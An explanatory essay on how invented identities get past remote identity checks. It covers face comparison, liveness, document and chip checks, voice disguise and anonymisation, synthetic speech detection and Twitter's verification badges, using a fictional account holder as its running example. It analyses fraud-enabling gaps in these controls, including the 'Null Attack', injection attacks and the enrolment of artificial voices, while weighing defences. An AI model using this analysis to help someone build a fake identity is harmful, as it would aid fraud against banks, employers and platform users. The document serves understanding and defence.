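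Face comparison software is already very accurate. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) held a Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which vendors entered the components of a remote check separately and under code names. The face comparison test involved 16 systems and 1,632 volunteers (Mobile ID World, *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*). Ten of the systems met all of DHS's minimum thresholds (Biometric Update, *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*). One of the best, from Paravision, wrongly matched fewer than one pair of strangers in 10,000 and rejected fewer than 0.08% of genuine users.

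The test did expose a weakness that identity thieves could exploit. On the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim, and only seven of the 16 systems kept false matches to an acceptable level. The person who invented Wrenfield doesn't need to exploit this weakness, because they don't have to resemble anybody.

Researchers have legitimate reasons to generate sets of matching images of invented people. In *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition*, Boutros, Struc and colleagues (2023) explain that collections of real faces raise legal and ethical problems, and that the creators of several widely used collections have withdrawn them. One artificial replacement has 100,000 invented people with five images each. They consider such a collection good if two images of the same invented person score about as similar as two photographs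 of a real person. A developer who meets that standard has, in effect, produced faces that pass a selfie comparison.

Boutros and colleagues also list ways to attack face recognition with synthetic images, including blending two people's faces, making a face that matches much of the population, faking a video of a particular person, and hiding a clue such as the user's age. They don't list enrolling an invented face without impersonating anyone, probably because face recognition would still be working properly.

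Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap ‘full identity packs’ undermine biometric security* describes research by AMLTRIX, an anti-money-laundering firm, on 25 dark-web markets and forums. Sellers offer a high-resolution scan of an identity document together with a matching selfie and a set of personal data. Some of these identities are stolen and some are fabricated, and a bank can't use the face comparison alone to tell which kind it has received.

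### Faces to match and faces to avoid

Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023), in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, devised a common notation for attacks on face comparison. A neural network, FM, turns each face image into a point in a space of many dimensions, and Dist measures how far apart two points are. Image A "impersonates" image B if

Dist(FM(A), FM(B)) ≤ th

and "dodges" B otherwise. Distances shrink as faces become more alike, so this is the earlier rule with the inequality reversed.

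The attacker chooses a set M of faces to match and a set D of faces to avoid, with no face in both. For an attack image x, let M(x) be the members of M within the threshold distance of x, and D(x) the members of D within that distance. The attacker looks for images x₁, …, xₙ that

- maximise the size of M(x₁) ∪ … ∪ M(xₙ), and
- minimise the size of D(x₁) ∪ … ∪ D(xₙ).

Each set can contain no faces, one face or several, which gives nine kinds of attack. Five cases matter most here:

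| Attacker's aim | Faces to match | Faces to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation, such as unlocking a stranger's phone | The owner's | None |
| Concealment, such as a lawyer entering a venue that has banned them | None | The lawyer's own |
| Both, such as a wanted criminal applying for a licence as someone else | The victim's | The criminal's own |
| "Master face", which matches as many people as possible | Thousands of people's | None |
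| Invented face | None | None |

Nazari and colleagues call the case with two empty sets the Null Attack and describe it as trivial because any valid face image is a solution. It is trivial as an image-processing problem, but the person who invented Wrenfield can still use such an image to open a bank account.

The definition of impersonation depends only on distance, so it doesn't distinguish a face with a rightful owner from a face without one. The portrait on the forged licence arguably belongs in M, since the selfie has to match it. The attack would then count as impersonation of a single face, but the "victim" would be a picture that the attacker made. Under the same definition, two holiday photographs of the same woman also count as impersonations of each other.

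In practice, the bank may search for repeated faces, and then Wrenfield's face must not match any existing customer's. A newly generated face will usually meet this condition by chance.

Nazari and colleagues tested the harder cases, using photographs of 5,749 people and full access to FaceNet, a face recognition model from 2015. From one picture of Albert Einstein they made nine nearly identical versions that together matched 58.5% of those people. The previous best set of nine images had matched 43.82%. With 80 images they matched more than 90%. Ten images designed to match 2,500 people matched 60.22% of them, and 56.9% of another 2,500 people whose photographs were not used in the design. Avoiding people was harder. When the researchers tried to match 2,500 people while avoiding 2,500 others, they matched about 51% of the first group and about 43% of the second.

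These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers attacked one old model with digital files and set its threshold to accept one stranger in 1,000, ten times as many as NIST allows. A stricter matcher should make master faces harder to produce, but it would not affect the Null Attack.

### Checks on the capture

Services add other controls to the face comparison. They are easy to lump together as "deepfake protection", but they establish quite different things.

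| Control | What a pass shows | Evidence that the named person exists |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness test | A living person was at the camera | None, since anyone can give a false name |
| Injection detection | The images probably came from a real camera | None |
| Inspection of the document image | The software found no sign of forgery | Some, if the software is good |
| Chip reading | A state signed these details and this portrait | Strong |
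| Lookup at the issuer | The issuer has a record with these details | Strong, but the face may not belong to the record |
| Search for repeated faces | This face has no other account here | None |

A liveness test can catch a generated face, because no living person has it. Suppose 1,000 people apply under invented names with forged licences, to a service whose document and liveness checks only just meet NIST's limits and fail independently of each other. The document check wrongly passes 100 of them. If all 100 hold a generated face up to the camera, the liveness test passes about seven. If they instead put their own portraits on the licences and show their own faces, it correctly passes nearly all of them, because they are live people. The liveness test therefore makes generated faces less useful, but a fraudster willing to be photographed can still invent every other detail of the identity.

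Liveness tests also vary considerably in quality. DHS tested 18 of them, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* indicates that only two met every threshold. One was Paravision's passive system, which needs no special action from the user. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. The other was Idemia's active system, which missed 3.3%, rejected 4.8% and took 23 seconds. Another active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the limit. The remaining 11 passive systems let too many attacks through.

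In an injection attack, a fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds forged images into the software. NIST warns that a biometric comparison does not prevent this. Liveness tests give some protection, because the forged images still have to pass them, but NIST considers that insufficient. It requires providers to look for signs that the images came from a genuine sensor and to analyse them for manipulation. Video calls with staff are also vulnerable, because a fraudster can feed forged video into the call.

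There is much less public evidence about injection detection than about liveness tests. NIST sets a maximum error rate for face comparison, liveness and document inspection, but not for injection detection. Providers must record how many test forgeries they miss, but they have to share those figures only with organisations that rely on their services and ask. In Europe, ANSSI and BSI expected compulsory testing against an injection-attack specification to begin at the end of 2026.

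NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* also treats video injection as impersonation, defining it as the use of a fake feed to impersonate a real person. It lists synthetic identity fraud separately, and the two threats share no remedies. A fake video of an invented person doesn't quite fit either definition, although a provider needs both sets of remedies to stop it. This gap probably matters little to providers who follow all the rules, because NIST's injection requirements apply to remote proofing whoever the video shows. But it could lead a bank to believe wrongly that buying injection detection also deals with synthetic identities.

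Academic work on AI-based defences has a similar emphasis. *AI-Based Identity Fraud Detection* (Zhang, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers and found two kinds of method used at the initial check: biometric recognition, and software that looks for visual anomalies in faces or documents. The review's definition of identity fraud includes creating a fake identity, but neither method establishes that a record of the person exists. The review covered only AI methods, so it would have missed an ordinary database lookup.

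### Checks that the person exists

The most common way to check remotely that a person exists is to inspect a picture of their identity document, and it works badly. Forgers no longer need much skill. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) profiles the creator of a website that let anyone produce realistic fake IDs with AI.

Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that DHS tested seven document checkers on identity documents from Maryland and California and on forgeries supplied through one of its own laboratories. Five of the seven accepted too many forgeries. One rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of forgeries.

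Only one checker met all the thresholds. It was apparently Microblink's, since the company's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* reports a false acceptance rate of 0.88% and a false rejection rate of 3.15%. Microblink gives DHS's threshold as 10%. NIST's limit for accepting forged documents is also 10%, so five of the seven products would have failed NIST's standard on these documents.

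The pass counts were ten of 16 for face comparison, two of 18 for liveness and one of seven for documents, but they are only roughly comparable because DHS set different thresholds for each component. Even so, the industry does best at comparing faces and worst at recognising forged documents, and a face comparison is worthless when the document is forged.

ANSSI and BSI point out that identity documents are designed mainly to be inspected in person. An official at a counter can feel raised printing, put the card under ultraviolet light and look at the microprint. A phone camera captures little of this. The agencies also note that Europe has no test standard for remote document checks comparable to its standards for biometrics.

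Reading a passport's chip avoids having to judge a picture. *Basics of ePassport Cryptography*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards, describes a chain of trust. The issuing country has a signing certificate, which authenticates the certificate of a document signer. The document signer uses a private key to sign the data on each chip. A passport reader checks the chip's signature against the signer's certificate, then that certificate against the country's. According to ICAO, if both checks succeed, the issuing state put the data there and nobody has altered it.

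The person who invented Wrenfield can generate a face but can't produce a state's signature for it. The portrait used in the comparison now comes from the passport office rather than the applicant, so a match is again evidence that the passport was issued to the applicant. A criminal could try to copy a real person's chip, including the signature, and ICAO describes optional security features for detecting copies. Even an undetected copy would contain the real person's portrait, which should not match the criminal's face.

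The signature is only as trustworthy as the office that issued the passport. Boutros and colleagues describe "morphed" portraits, which blend two people's faces into one image that matches both. If a passport office accepts such a portrait, the state will sign it, and both people can use the passport.

Chip reading also faces legal obstacles. ANSSI and BSI want it to be the main method wherever possible, but say that some countries' laws restrict it. Biometric Update's *EU cybersecurity agency outlines good practices for remote identity proofing* reports that the agency also favours chip scanning and lookups in document registries. But the agency found that private companies' right to read chips varies across the EU, and that there is no central registry of identity documents.

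In the United States, a service can compare the details on a driving licence with state records through the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators. Like the Social Security check, this catches a wholly invented Wrenfield but not someone using a real person's details, and such details are plentiful. Arntz (2026), in *153M+ driver’s licenses for sale on new dark web platform*, reports that scans of more than 153 million licences were for sale online and that the FBI was investigating a possible breach.

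A fraudster with one of those scans could put a different portrait beside the real name and number. The lookup would confirm the details, and the selfie would match the portrait. To catch this, the service has to compare the selfie with the portrait in the issuer's records. NIST permits that, but also accepts a comparison with the portrait on the document.

Searching for repeated faces can limit how many identities one person invents, though it doesn't test whether a claimed person exists. In a 2024 comment to NIST, Turbeville, of the identity verification company ID.me, argued that the guidelines should explicitly recommend such searches against synthetic identities. NIST's final text leaves the searches optional.

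ID.me has a commercial interest in the answer, but Turbeville has a point. Searching for repeated faces is of little use on its own, because a fraudster can generate a new face for every account. But if liveness tests and injection detection force the fraudster to show a real face, the supply of faces is limited and the search becomes worthwhile. These controls then help to catch invented identities, though only once a face is used for a second account.

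### Fake remote employees

Employers who hire people they never meet in person have a similar problem. PYMNTS's *Fake Employees Are Banks’ Newest Insider Threat* (2026) describes workers who use stolen identities, altered video and AI-generated documents to get through interviews and background checks. In April 2026, a US court sentenced two US residents who had helped place fraudulent workers in more than 100 American companies. The operation used the identities of more than 80 Americans and earned more than $5 million for the North Korean government.

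These workers combine impersonation with invention. Suppose a company hires "Daniel Reyes", whose name, birth date and Social Security number belong to a real man in Ohio. The face in the interview is someone else's or generated. The background check succeeds because Reyes exists and has a clean record. The company has never seen the real Reyes, so the face on the video call only has to match the one on the documents the applicant sent.

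In Nazari and colleagues' notation, this is still the Null Attack, since the worker's face doesn't have to match Reyes's or avoid anyone's. The impersonation is entirely in the text. A registry check confirms that the person exists and a face comparison confirms a match, but neither shows that the face and the record belong to different people. It is unclear how many of the workers in the April case altered or generated a face, but an employer with no independent portrait of Reyes could be deceived by a worker who did neither.

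The company could catch the substitution by reading the chip in Reyes's passport or by comparing the applicant with the portrait his state holds. If it does neither, it gives the worker a laptop and a login. According to PYMNTS, fraudulent transfers by such workers are a smaller concern than what they can read at a bank, including customer records and the bank's fraud-detection models.

The real Reyes may notice, perhaps when the tax authorities ask about wages he never earned. He would complain that someone had used his name and number, but the company would still have to find out who it had hired.

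## Disguised and artificial voices

Some banks and call centres recognise customers by voice, so callers don't need a password or security questions. Speaker verification works much like face comparison: it tests whether the caller sounds like the person who enrolled. But a voice is easier to change than a face, and a caller can now use a wholly artificial one. Researchers have studied callers who copy someone else's voice as well as callers who hide their own, an aim that biometrics standards call concealment.

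### How speaker verification works

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expose Your Disguise*, describe how a typical system represents a voice. At enrolment, a neural network turns each of several recordings of the customer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents how the voice sounds. The system stores the average as the customer's template. On a later call, the network turns the new recording into another vector, v, and the system compares it with v_c, the template for the claimed customer c. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

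cos(v, v_c) = (v · v_c) / (‖v‖ ‖v_c‖)

The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system then applies a threshold, as in face comparison.

The network learns from recordings of thousands of people to produce similar vectors for recordings of the same speaker and dissimilar vectors for recordings of different speakers. *When Automatic Voice Disguise Meets Automatic Speaker Verification* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes one such network, which was trained on more than 7,000 speakers and reduces each recording to 200 numbers.

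This calculation works the same way whether a person or software produced the sound. If a speech generator uses the same artificial voice every time, its recordings should give similar vectors, and the system will match them.

Researchers usually report accuracy as an equal error rate (EER). They adjust the threshold until the share of strangers accepted equals the share of genuine speakers rejected, and that share is the EER. Random guessing would give an EER of 50%. Zheng and colleagues measured an EER of 2.06% on undisguised speech, so their system accepted about one stranger in 49 and rejected genuine speakers at the same rate.

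### What counts as an error

A bank seldom wants the two errors to be equally common, since letting a thief into an account costs more than asking a customer to try again. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed a measure that lets the evaluator set the costs and that also covers fake voices. Its full name is the architecture-agnostic detection cost function, because it applies to any system that produces a single score, however the system works inside:

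a-DCF = C_miss·π_tar·P_miss + C_fa,non·π_non·P_fa,non + C_fa,spf·π_spf·P_fa,spf

Each product is the cost of an error (C) times the share of calls in which it could happen (π) times the rate at which it happens in those calls (P).

- C_miss·π_tar·P_miss covers genuine customers, or "targets". C_miss is the cost of rejecting one, π_tar is their share of all calls, and P_miss is the share of them that the system rejects.
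- C_fa,non·π_non·P_fa,non covers strangers who claim the customer's account but make no effort to sound like the customer. C_fa,non is the cost of accepting one, π_non is their share of calls, and P_fa,non is the share of them that the system accepts.
- C_fa,spf·π_spf·P_fa,spf covers spoofs in the same way. A spoof is a call in which an attacker uses synthetic or converted speech to imitate the customer whose account they claim.

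The three shares add up to 1. The evaluator chooses them to suit the application instead of counting them in the test data.

In one of their sample settings, Shim and colleagues assume that 94% of calls come from genuine customers, 1% from strangers and 5% from spoofs. They make either kind of false accept ten times as costly as a rejected customer. Suppose that a system rejects 2% of genuine customers and accepts 1% of strangers and 10% of spoofs (these error rates are illustrative). Then

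a-DCF = (1 × 0.94 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.01 × 0.01) + (10 × 0.05 × 0.10) = 0.0188 + 0.0010 + 0.0500 = 0.0698

Spoofs make up one call in 20 but account for more than two thirds of the cost. To make the cost easier to interpret, Shim and colleagues divide it by the lower of the costs of two trivial systems, one that rejects everybody (0.94) and one that accepts everybody (0.60). This system's cost is about 12% of the cost of accepting everybody, which is the same as having no check.

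Suppose that the inventor of Tobias Wrenfield, the made-up account holder, enrols an artificial voice that imitates nobody and uses it on every later call. Accepting those calls counts as correct, because the only category left for the caller is genuine customer. The caller is not a stranger, since the voice matches the template, and the call is not a spoof of the claimed speaker, since "Wrenfield" has never had any other voice.

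Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 calls come from people with an enrolled artificial voice, and that the system treats them like other customers. It accepts 196 of them and rejects four, and only the four rejections count as errors. The bank could instead decide that synthetic speech is never acceptable, whoever it sounds like, which would make all 200 calls spoofs. Shim and colleagues leave room for this in their definitions, since they want the score to reflect whether the speech is "bonafide" as well as whether it matches.

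| Per 10,000 calls | Enrolled artificial voices count as customers | Enrolled artificial voices count as spoofs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers rejected | 188 | 184 |
| Strangers accepted | 1 | 1 |
| Spoofs accepted | 50 | 246 |
| a-DCF | 0.0698 | 0.2654 |

Both columns have the same calls and system decisions, but the cost nearly quadruples. A bank that never considers the matter will probably get the lower figure, because Wrenfield's inventor enrolled like any other customer and nobody has a reason to label the recordings as fake.

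To reject such callers, the bank needs a spoof detector, which scores how likely speech is to be synthetic. Systems commonly accept a call only if it passes both the detector and the speaker comparison. The bank would also have to run the detector at enrolment, because otherwise it would open Wrenfield's account and reject him only on later calls.

### Watch lists

A disguise does show up as an error when the system is searching for a known person. Suppose a bank keeps voice templates of 500 people who have defrauded it and compares each new caller with all of them. If one of them calls and alters their voice enough, every similarity score falls below the threshold and the bank misses the match. The caller could then enrol the altered voice under an invented name and pass every later one-to-one check.

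Researchers can count missed matches because they know who is speaking in each recording. The bank doesn't know, so a missed match looks like an ordinary call from a new customer.

### Reversing a disguise

Zheng and colleagues tried to undo three kinds of disguise. *Pitch scaling* multiplies all the frequencies in a voice by the same factor, which is 2^(α/12) for a shift of α semitones. *Frequency warping* stretches some parts of the frequency range more than others, as though the speaker's vocal tract had changed length. *Voice conversion* makes one person's speech sound like that of another specific person.

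| Disguise | EER without restoration | EER after the best restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch scaling | 38.8% | 7.1% |
| Frequency warping | 34.4% | 18.5% |
| Voice conversion | 43.9% | 43.5% |

One method for correcting altered pitch uses speaker verification to find the right correction. It reverses each of 23 possible shifts, from 11 semitones down to 11 semitones up, compares each result with a recording of the suspect, and keeps the closest match. This works because only the shift has to be guessed. But it also gives an innocent person 23 chances to resemble the suspect, and it made verification worse on recordings with no disguise.

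Listeners heard 30 pairs of recordings, with the pitch of one recording in each pair altered. They misjudged half of the pairs before restoration and four of the 30 after it.

Voice conversion has no single setting that an investigator can reverse. Zheng and colleagues tried to undo it with pitch scaling and frequency warping, which hardly helped. They had expected a rough approximation at best, and they used a conversion tool from 2018 and only eight source speakers. Their result reasonably reflects what investigators could do in 2020, but it doesn't show that a converted voice is untraceable.

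### Voice anonymisation

The same techniques protect people who have good reason to hide their voices. A call centre might want another company to analyse its recordings without learning who the callers are. The VoicePrivacy initiative, which researchers founded in 2020, runs contests to develop tools for this. Entrants in the 2024 contest had to hide the speaker's identity while preserving the words and the emotion. Under the rules in *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024), the result should sound like a different "pseudo-speaker", who may be "an artificial voice not corresponding to any real speaker".

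However, the 2024 rules would not produce a voice suitable for logging in, because a caller needs an invented voice that is stable and unique to them. Entrants had to choose a pseudo-speaker independently for each utterance or use a single one for everybody. With the first method, a caller would probably fail to match their own template, and with the second, they would also match other people's. The 2020 and 2022 contests came closer, since entrants anonymised test recordings speaker by speaker.

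To test an anonymiser, the organisers assume an attacker who has recordings of the possible speakers and a copy of the anonymiser. The attacker runs the known recordings through the anonymiser, trains a speaker verification system on anonymised speech, and looks for matches. In this test, a high equal error rate (EER) means good privacy, although it would be a failure for a bank's voice login.

*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the 36 systems entered in 2024 reached an EER of at least 40%, although two of the six broke the contest's rules. The highest EER, 49.5%, came from a system that transcribed the speech and then read the transcript aloud with a text-to-speech program. The new version kept almost nothing of the original voice and little of the emotion. A program that sorted recordings into four emotions averaged 71% accuracy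 on the original speech and 31% on the new version, where guessing would give 25%.

These results depend on the strength of the attack as well as on the anonymiser. In a follow-up contest, teams attacked seven of the anonymisers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original attack had achieved EERs of 27.3% to 42.8% against them, compared with 4.6% on unprocessed speech. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) found that the best new attacks lowered these EERs by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% in relative terms. The best anonymisers still kept the EER above 25%.

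The organisers' 2026 paper gives the final figures for the strongest anonymisers as 20% or more in its discussion, but puts four of them below 20% in its conclusion. The higher figure is more plausible, because the lowest of those four started at 40.4%, and the largest reported reduction, 18 points, would leave it at about 22%.

The contest's evaluation set helps show what such rates mean for privacy. It has 997 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 20,653 from different speakers. Suppose the attacker uses the equal-error threshold and treats every accepted pair as a match.

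| Speech | EER | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 4.6% | 951 | 950 | 50% |
| Anonymised, stronger attack | 25% | 748 | 5,163 | 13% |
| Anonymised, original attack | 42% | 578 | 8,674 | 6% |
| Perfectly anonymised | 50% | about 499 | about 10,327 | 5% |

At an EER of 25%, a match would be weak evidence in court, but it would still help the attacker because it is almost three times as likely to be correct as one chosen at random.

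The table may also make anonymised speakers look safer than they are. An attacker could set a stricter threshold and keep only the most convincing matches. The contest scored each anonymised recording separately, whereas someone attacking a podcast could combine dozens of episodes that obviously have the same host. Tomashenko and colleagues point out in their 2026 results paper that the EER is an average, so it can hide individuals who remain easy to recognise.

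Attacks have improved since then. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (2026) describes an attack system first trained on a very large quantity of voice-converted speech. Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, tested it on two of the 2024 baseline anonymisers. The EER fell from 30.3% to 14.3% for one and from 34.3% to 21.3% for the other. *LiveAnon* (2026) cautions against directly comparing scores from the 2024 and 2026 challenges, because the attacker changed. Here the anonymisers stayed the same, so the comparison shows how much a better attack can achieve. A recording that seemed safe to publish in 2024 may be much easier to trace now, and the speaker can't withdraw copies that others already have.

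Panariello and colleagues propose protecting the recordings that an attacker would use for comparison. Before posting a video under their own name, a speaker adds faint noise to the sound. If an attacker runs the recording through the anonymiser, the noise makes the output largely unintelligible and therefore useless as a reference. With a moderate limit on the noise, the equal error rate (EER) against the 2026 attack rose to 44.5% for the first anonymiser and 47.4% for the second. The method can't protect anyone whose untreated recordings are already online.

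### Recovering the original speaker

Like these attackers, investigators want to identify the person behind a disguised voice. Zhang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Ant Group, built a system called TRIDENT to do this for converted voices. They cite a 2024 case in which an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about HK$200 million after a video call with fraudsters posing as senior executives. Those fraudsters impersonated real people, but voice conversion also starts from a real person's speech when the new voice is invented, and traces of the original voice may remain.

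TRIDENT contains a main neural network and two auxiliary ones. One auxiliary network learns to recognise the conversion method, since different methods distort the original voice in different ways. The other learns the voice the speaker has adopted, and training pushes the main network's output away from that voice. The main network produces an estimate of the original speaker's vector, which investigators can compare with a database of known voices.

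Zhang and colleagues tested TRIDENT on 40 speakers and seven conversion methods, with three reference recordings of each speaker. TRIDENT ranked the right speaker first for 90.99% of converted recordings, compared with 78.91% for Revelio, an earlier recovery system. An ordinary speaker recognition network averaged about 7%, where guessing would give 2.5%. Converted voices are therefore far easier to trace than Zheng and colleagues' 2020 results suggested, although the two tests used different speakers and conversion tools.

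TRIDENT achieved its 90.99% accuracy under favourable conditions. It had seen all seven methods in training, and the right speaker was always among the 40. On four of the methods, accuracy fell from an average of about 95% with 40 speakers to 81.54% when Zhang and colleagues increased the number to 100. Across all seven methods, accuracy averaged about 79% over an ordinary phone connection, which many of a bank's callers would use, and about 80% when TRIDENT had only one reference recording per speaker.

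Converting a voice twice disguised it less than one might expect. Applying two different methods in succession reduced accuracy to 82%, and applying the same method twice, with a different target voice each time, reduced it to 89%.

The database is a more serious limitation, because TRIDENT can at best return no match if the person behind Wrenfield's voice has never enrolled anywhere that investigators can search. Investigators can then store the recovered voiceprint in case the person turns up later. Zhang and colleagues consider a large database realistic because social media companies, banks and prisons already collect voices. A bank might also use recovered voiceprints for a uniqueness check and discover that four customers with different voices are really one person.

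A large database of voices would also endanger people who disguise their voices for good reasons. Zhang and colleagues treat anonymisation as a separate problem, but Panariello and colleagues note that the leading anonymisers work much like voice conversion, so someone with such a database could probably adapt a tool like TRIDENT to identify a whistleblower.

None of this works on text-to-speech. Zhang and colleagues exclude it because it "leaves no source voiceprint to be recovered". If Wrenfield's inventor types Wrenfield's side of the conversation, the inventor's own voice never enters the recording. Zhang and colleagues say that TRIDENT could still identify the speech program, but many people may use the same one. They also consider text-to-speech too slow and too flat for live fraud. That assumption is no longer safe, because companies already sell artificial voices that hold phone conversations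 in real time.

### Detecting synthetic speech

If the bank can't identify the speaker, it can still try to detect artificial speech and refuse it. Detectors can do this very well on familiar material. Shim and colleagues rescored entries from a 2022 contest that used synthetic and converted speech from a 2019 collection. The best entry separated genuine customers from spoofs with an equal error rate of 0.17%.

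That result is unlikely to hold for a voice made with this year's software. A detector is trained on known generators and generally does worse on new ones, because they may not leave the same traces. The drop can be large in the related problem of speaker recovery, where Zhang and colleagues found that Revelio's accuracy fell below 10% on unfamiliar conversion methods. TRIDENT did better, placing the right speaker among its top five 93% of the time, but it was choosing among known speakers and had been trained on related methods. A bank's detector has to handle whichever generator the fraudster picks, often over a phone line that removes some of the detail.

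The bank can retrain its detector as new generators appear. Until it does, the detector's published accuracy applies to fakes made with older generators, and the bank may not learn about the fakes it missed because there is no victim to complain.

Better detection would not help lawful users of artificial voices. A woman who has lost her speech to motor neurone disease may talk through a device, perhaps in a voice built from old recordings of herself. When she enrols that voice with her bank and uses it on every call, she does the same thing as Wrenfield's inventor, and her voice may be just as artificial.

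Suppose that 150 of the 200 artificial-voice calls in the earlier example come from people like her and 50 come from fraudsters. A perfect detector rejects all 200. If the bank treats synthetic speech as spoofing, every rejection improves its a-DCF, including the 150 rejections of honest customers. If it treats enrolled artificial voices as customers, accepting the 50 fraudsters counts as a success. The bank could label the two groups differently when it measures performance, but the detector still could not distinguish them by sound.

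They differ in whether the named customer exists and owns the account. The bank can investigate by checking her identity document against the issuer's records, and it can let her log in with a passcode instead of her voice. As with a registry mismatch, the bank should treat the detector's alarm as a reason to look again, and it should probably record the outcome so that the 150 honest customers don't face the extra check on every call.

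Fraudsters can also avoid the detector by speaking in their own voices under invented names. The bank can then search for repeated voices, as it can for repeated faces, but a voice search produces many false matches. The most accurate system that Shim and colleagues compared had an equal error rate of 0.11%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly accepted 0.11% of ordinary strangers and wrongly rejected 0.11% of customers. At that threshold, a new caller compared with a million existing customers would wrongly match about 1,100 of them. The bank could use a stricter threshold, which would miss more repeat callers, or look only at accounts that also share a phone number or address.

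## Verification badges and fake accounts on social platforms

Social platforms usually let people register under any name, and a password protects an invented person's account as well as it protects a real person's. Twitter (now X) began putting badges on some accounts to help readers tell which were genuine.

### What the verified badge showed

In 2009 Tony La Russa, manager of the St. Louis Cardinals baseball team, sued Twitter over fake posts in his name. The Register's *Twitter fights celeb imposters with Verified Account scheme* (2009) mentions many other fake celebrity profiles from the same months. Twitter (2009) described the lawsuit as "bordering on frivolous", but on the same day, 6 June, it announced a trial of "Verified Accounts". The first badges would go to public officials, artists, athletes and other well-known people "at risk of impersonation". La Russa's side had quietly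 dropped the case by July, according to Data & Society's *A Working History of the Verified Internet*.

Until then Twitter had acted on complaints, suspending or deleting an impersonator's account or transferring control of it. A transfer makes sense only if the name has a rightful owner. The badge let readers identify the owner's account without waiting for a complaint. Twitter's example was Gavin Newsom, then mayor of San Francisco, whose official website linked to his account. An impostor could copy Newsom's photograph but couldn't add a link to his website. In the earlier notation, the badge showed that the account's registrant, e(c), was the rightful owner of the name, o(c).

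The badge never helped readers judge accounts that didn't claim to belong to a known person. Suppose someone joins Twitter as Tobias Wrenfield, an invented retired surveyor who complains about bus fares. Wrenfield isn't famous, so the account has no badge, and readers can't conclude anything from its absence. Twitter cautioned that accounts without a badge were not necessarily fake, since "the vast majority of Twitter accounts are not impersonators", but Wrenfield's account is fake even though it doesn't impersonate anyone.

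### A badge for an invented candidate

In December 2019 Twitter began offering badges to candidates in US primary elections for Congress and governorships. It used lists from Ballotpedia, a nonprofit encyclopedia of American politics, to find their accounts. Riley Walz, a 17-year-old student, wanted to know whether anyone would check that a candidate existed.

*This Candidate Does Not Exist* (Walz, 2020) describes how a high school student invented "Andrew Walz", a fictional candidate for Congress in Rhode Island. The student made a campaign website in about 20 minutes, took a portrait from a site that generates faces of people who don't exist, and sent the details to Ballotpedia, which listed the candidate within a week. On 7 February 2020, Twitter emailed to offer a verification badge and asked only for a header image. The badge appeared two days later. The account still had only ten followers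 late that month, according to CNN's *High School Student Creates Fake 2020 Congressional Candidate, Twitter Verifies The Account*.

A Twitter spokesperson had described the company's worst case as one in which "we verify someone who isn't actually the candidate". That is impersonation, which requires a real candidate. Comparing an account with a campaign website and a Ballotpedia entry is a reasonable way to catch an impostor, who controls neither. But the student had supplied the information for all three, so they matched. Meanwhile, Jannquell Peters, a real candidate in Georgia, had been asking for a badge since December. Twitter told CNN that her badge was delayed because her website linked to her campaign team's account instead of her own.

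Twitter suspended the invented candidate's account after CNN asked about him. Ballotpedia admitted that its lists had mixed candidates who had officially filed with those who had only declared, and it began requiring a Federal Election Commission number. Filing false information is illegal, so the new rule should deter pranksters, but the number shows only that somebody filed a form, not that the candidate exists.

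### Selling the badge

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Fortune (2024) reports that in 2023 the company began giving badges only to people who paid for them, from $8 a month, and removed them from many celebrities. Many accounts with badges then impersonated someone else. The company, now called X, says the badge shows that an account has a paid subscription and does not mean that it "has been ID verified". Buyers also skip the old review of whether an account was active, notable and authentic.

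Selling badges therefore defeated their original purpose of protecting well-known people from impostors. It also meant that the inventor of a fake person like Wrenfield could buy him a badge, which previously required a mistake by the platform, like Twitter's in 2020.

In December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million for the badge and two other breaches of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the law doesn't require platforms to verify users, but forbids them to claim falsely that they have. X now calls badge holders "premium" instead of "verified", according to Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still contesting the fine. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report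 that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case.

The new wording is accurate, but many readers learned over 13 years to treat the badge as a sign of authenticity. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues that the badge still gives scammers false credibility, and that in July 2026 they could get it for as little as $3 a month.

### Impersonation rules and coordination rules

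Platforms also have rules against impersonation, which protect a particular person or organisation, who can complain and perhaps recover the name. Many platforms separately prohibit "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", a term that Facebook popularised for groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who runs them. This second kind of rule applies even if nobody's name has been taken, but only to groups of accounts.

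| Case | Impersonation rule | Coordination rule |
|---|---|---|
| A fake account in a mayor's name | Applies | Usually doesn't apply |
| 1,000 invented people with one operator, all reposting the same messages | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| One invented nurse arguing about vaccines | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, because she acts alone |
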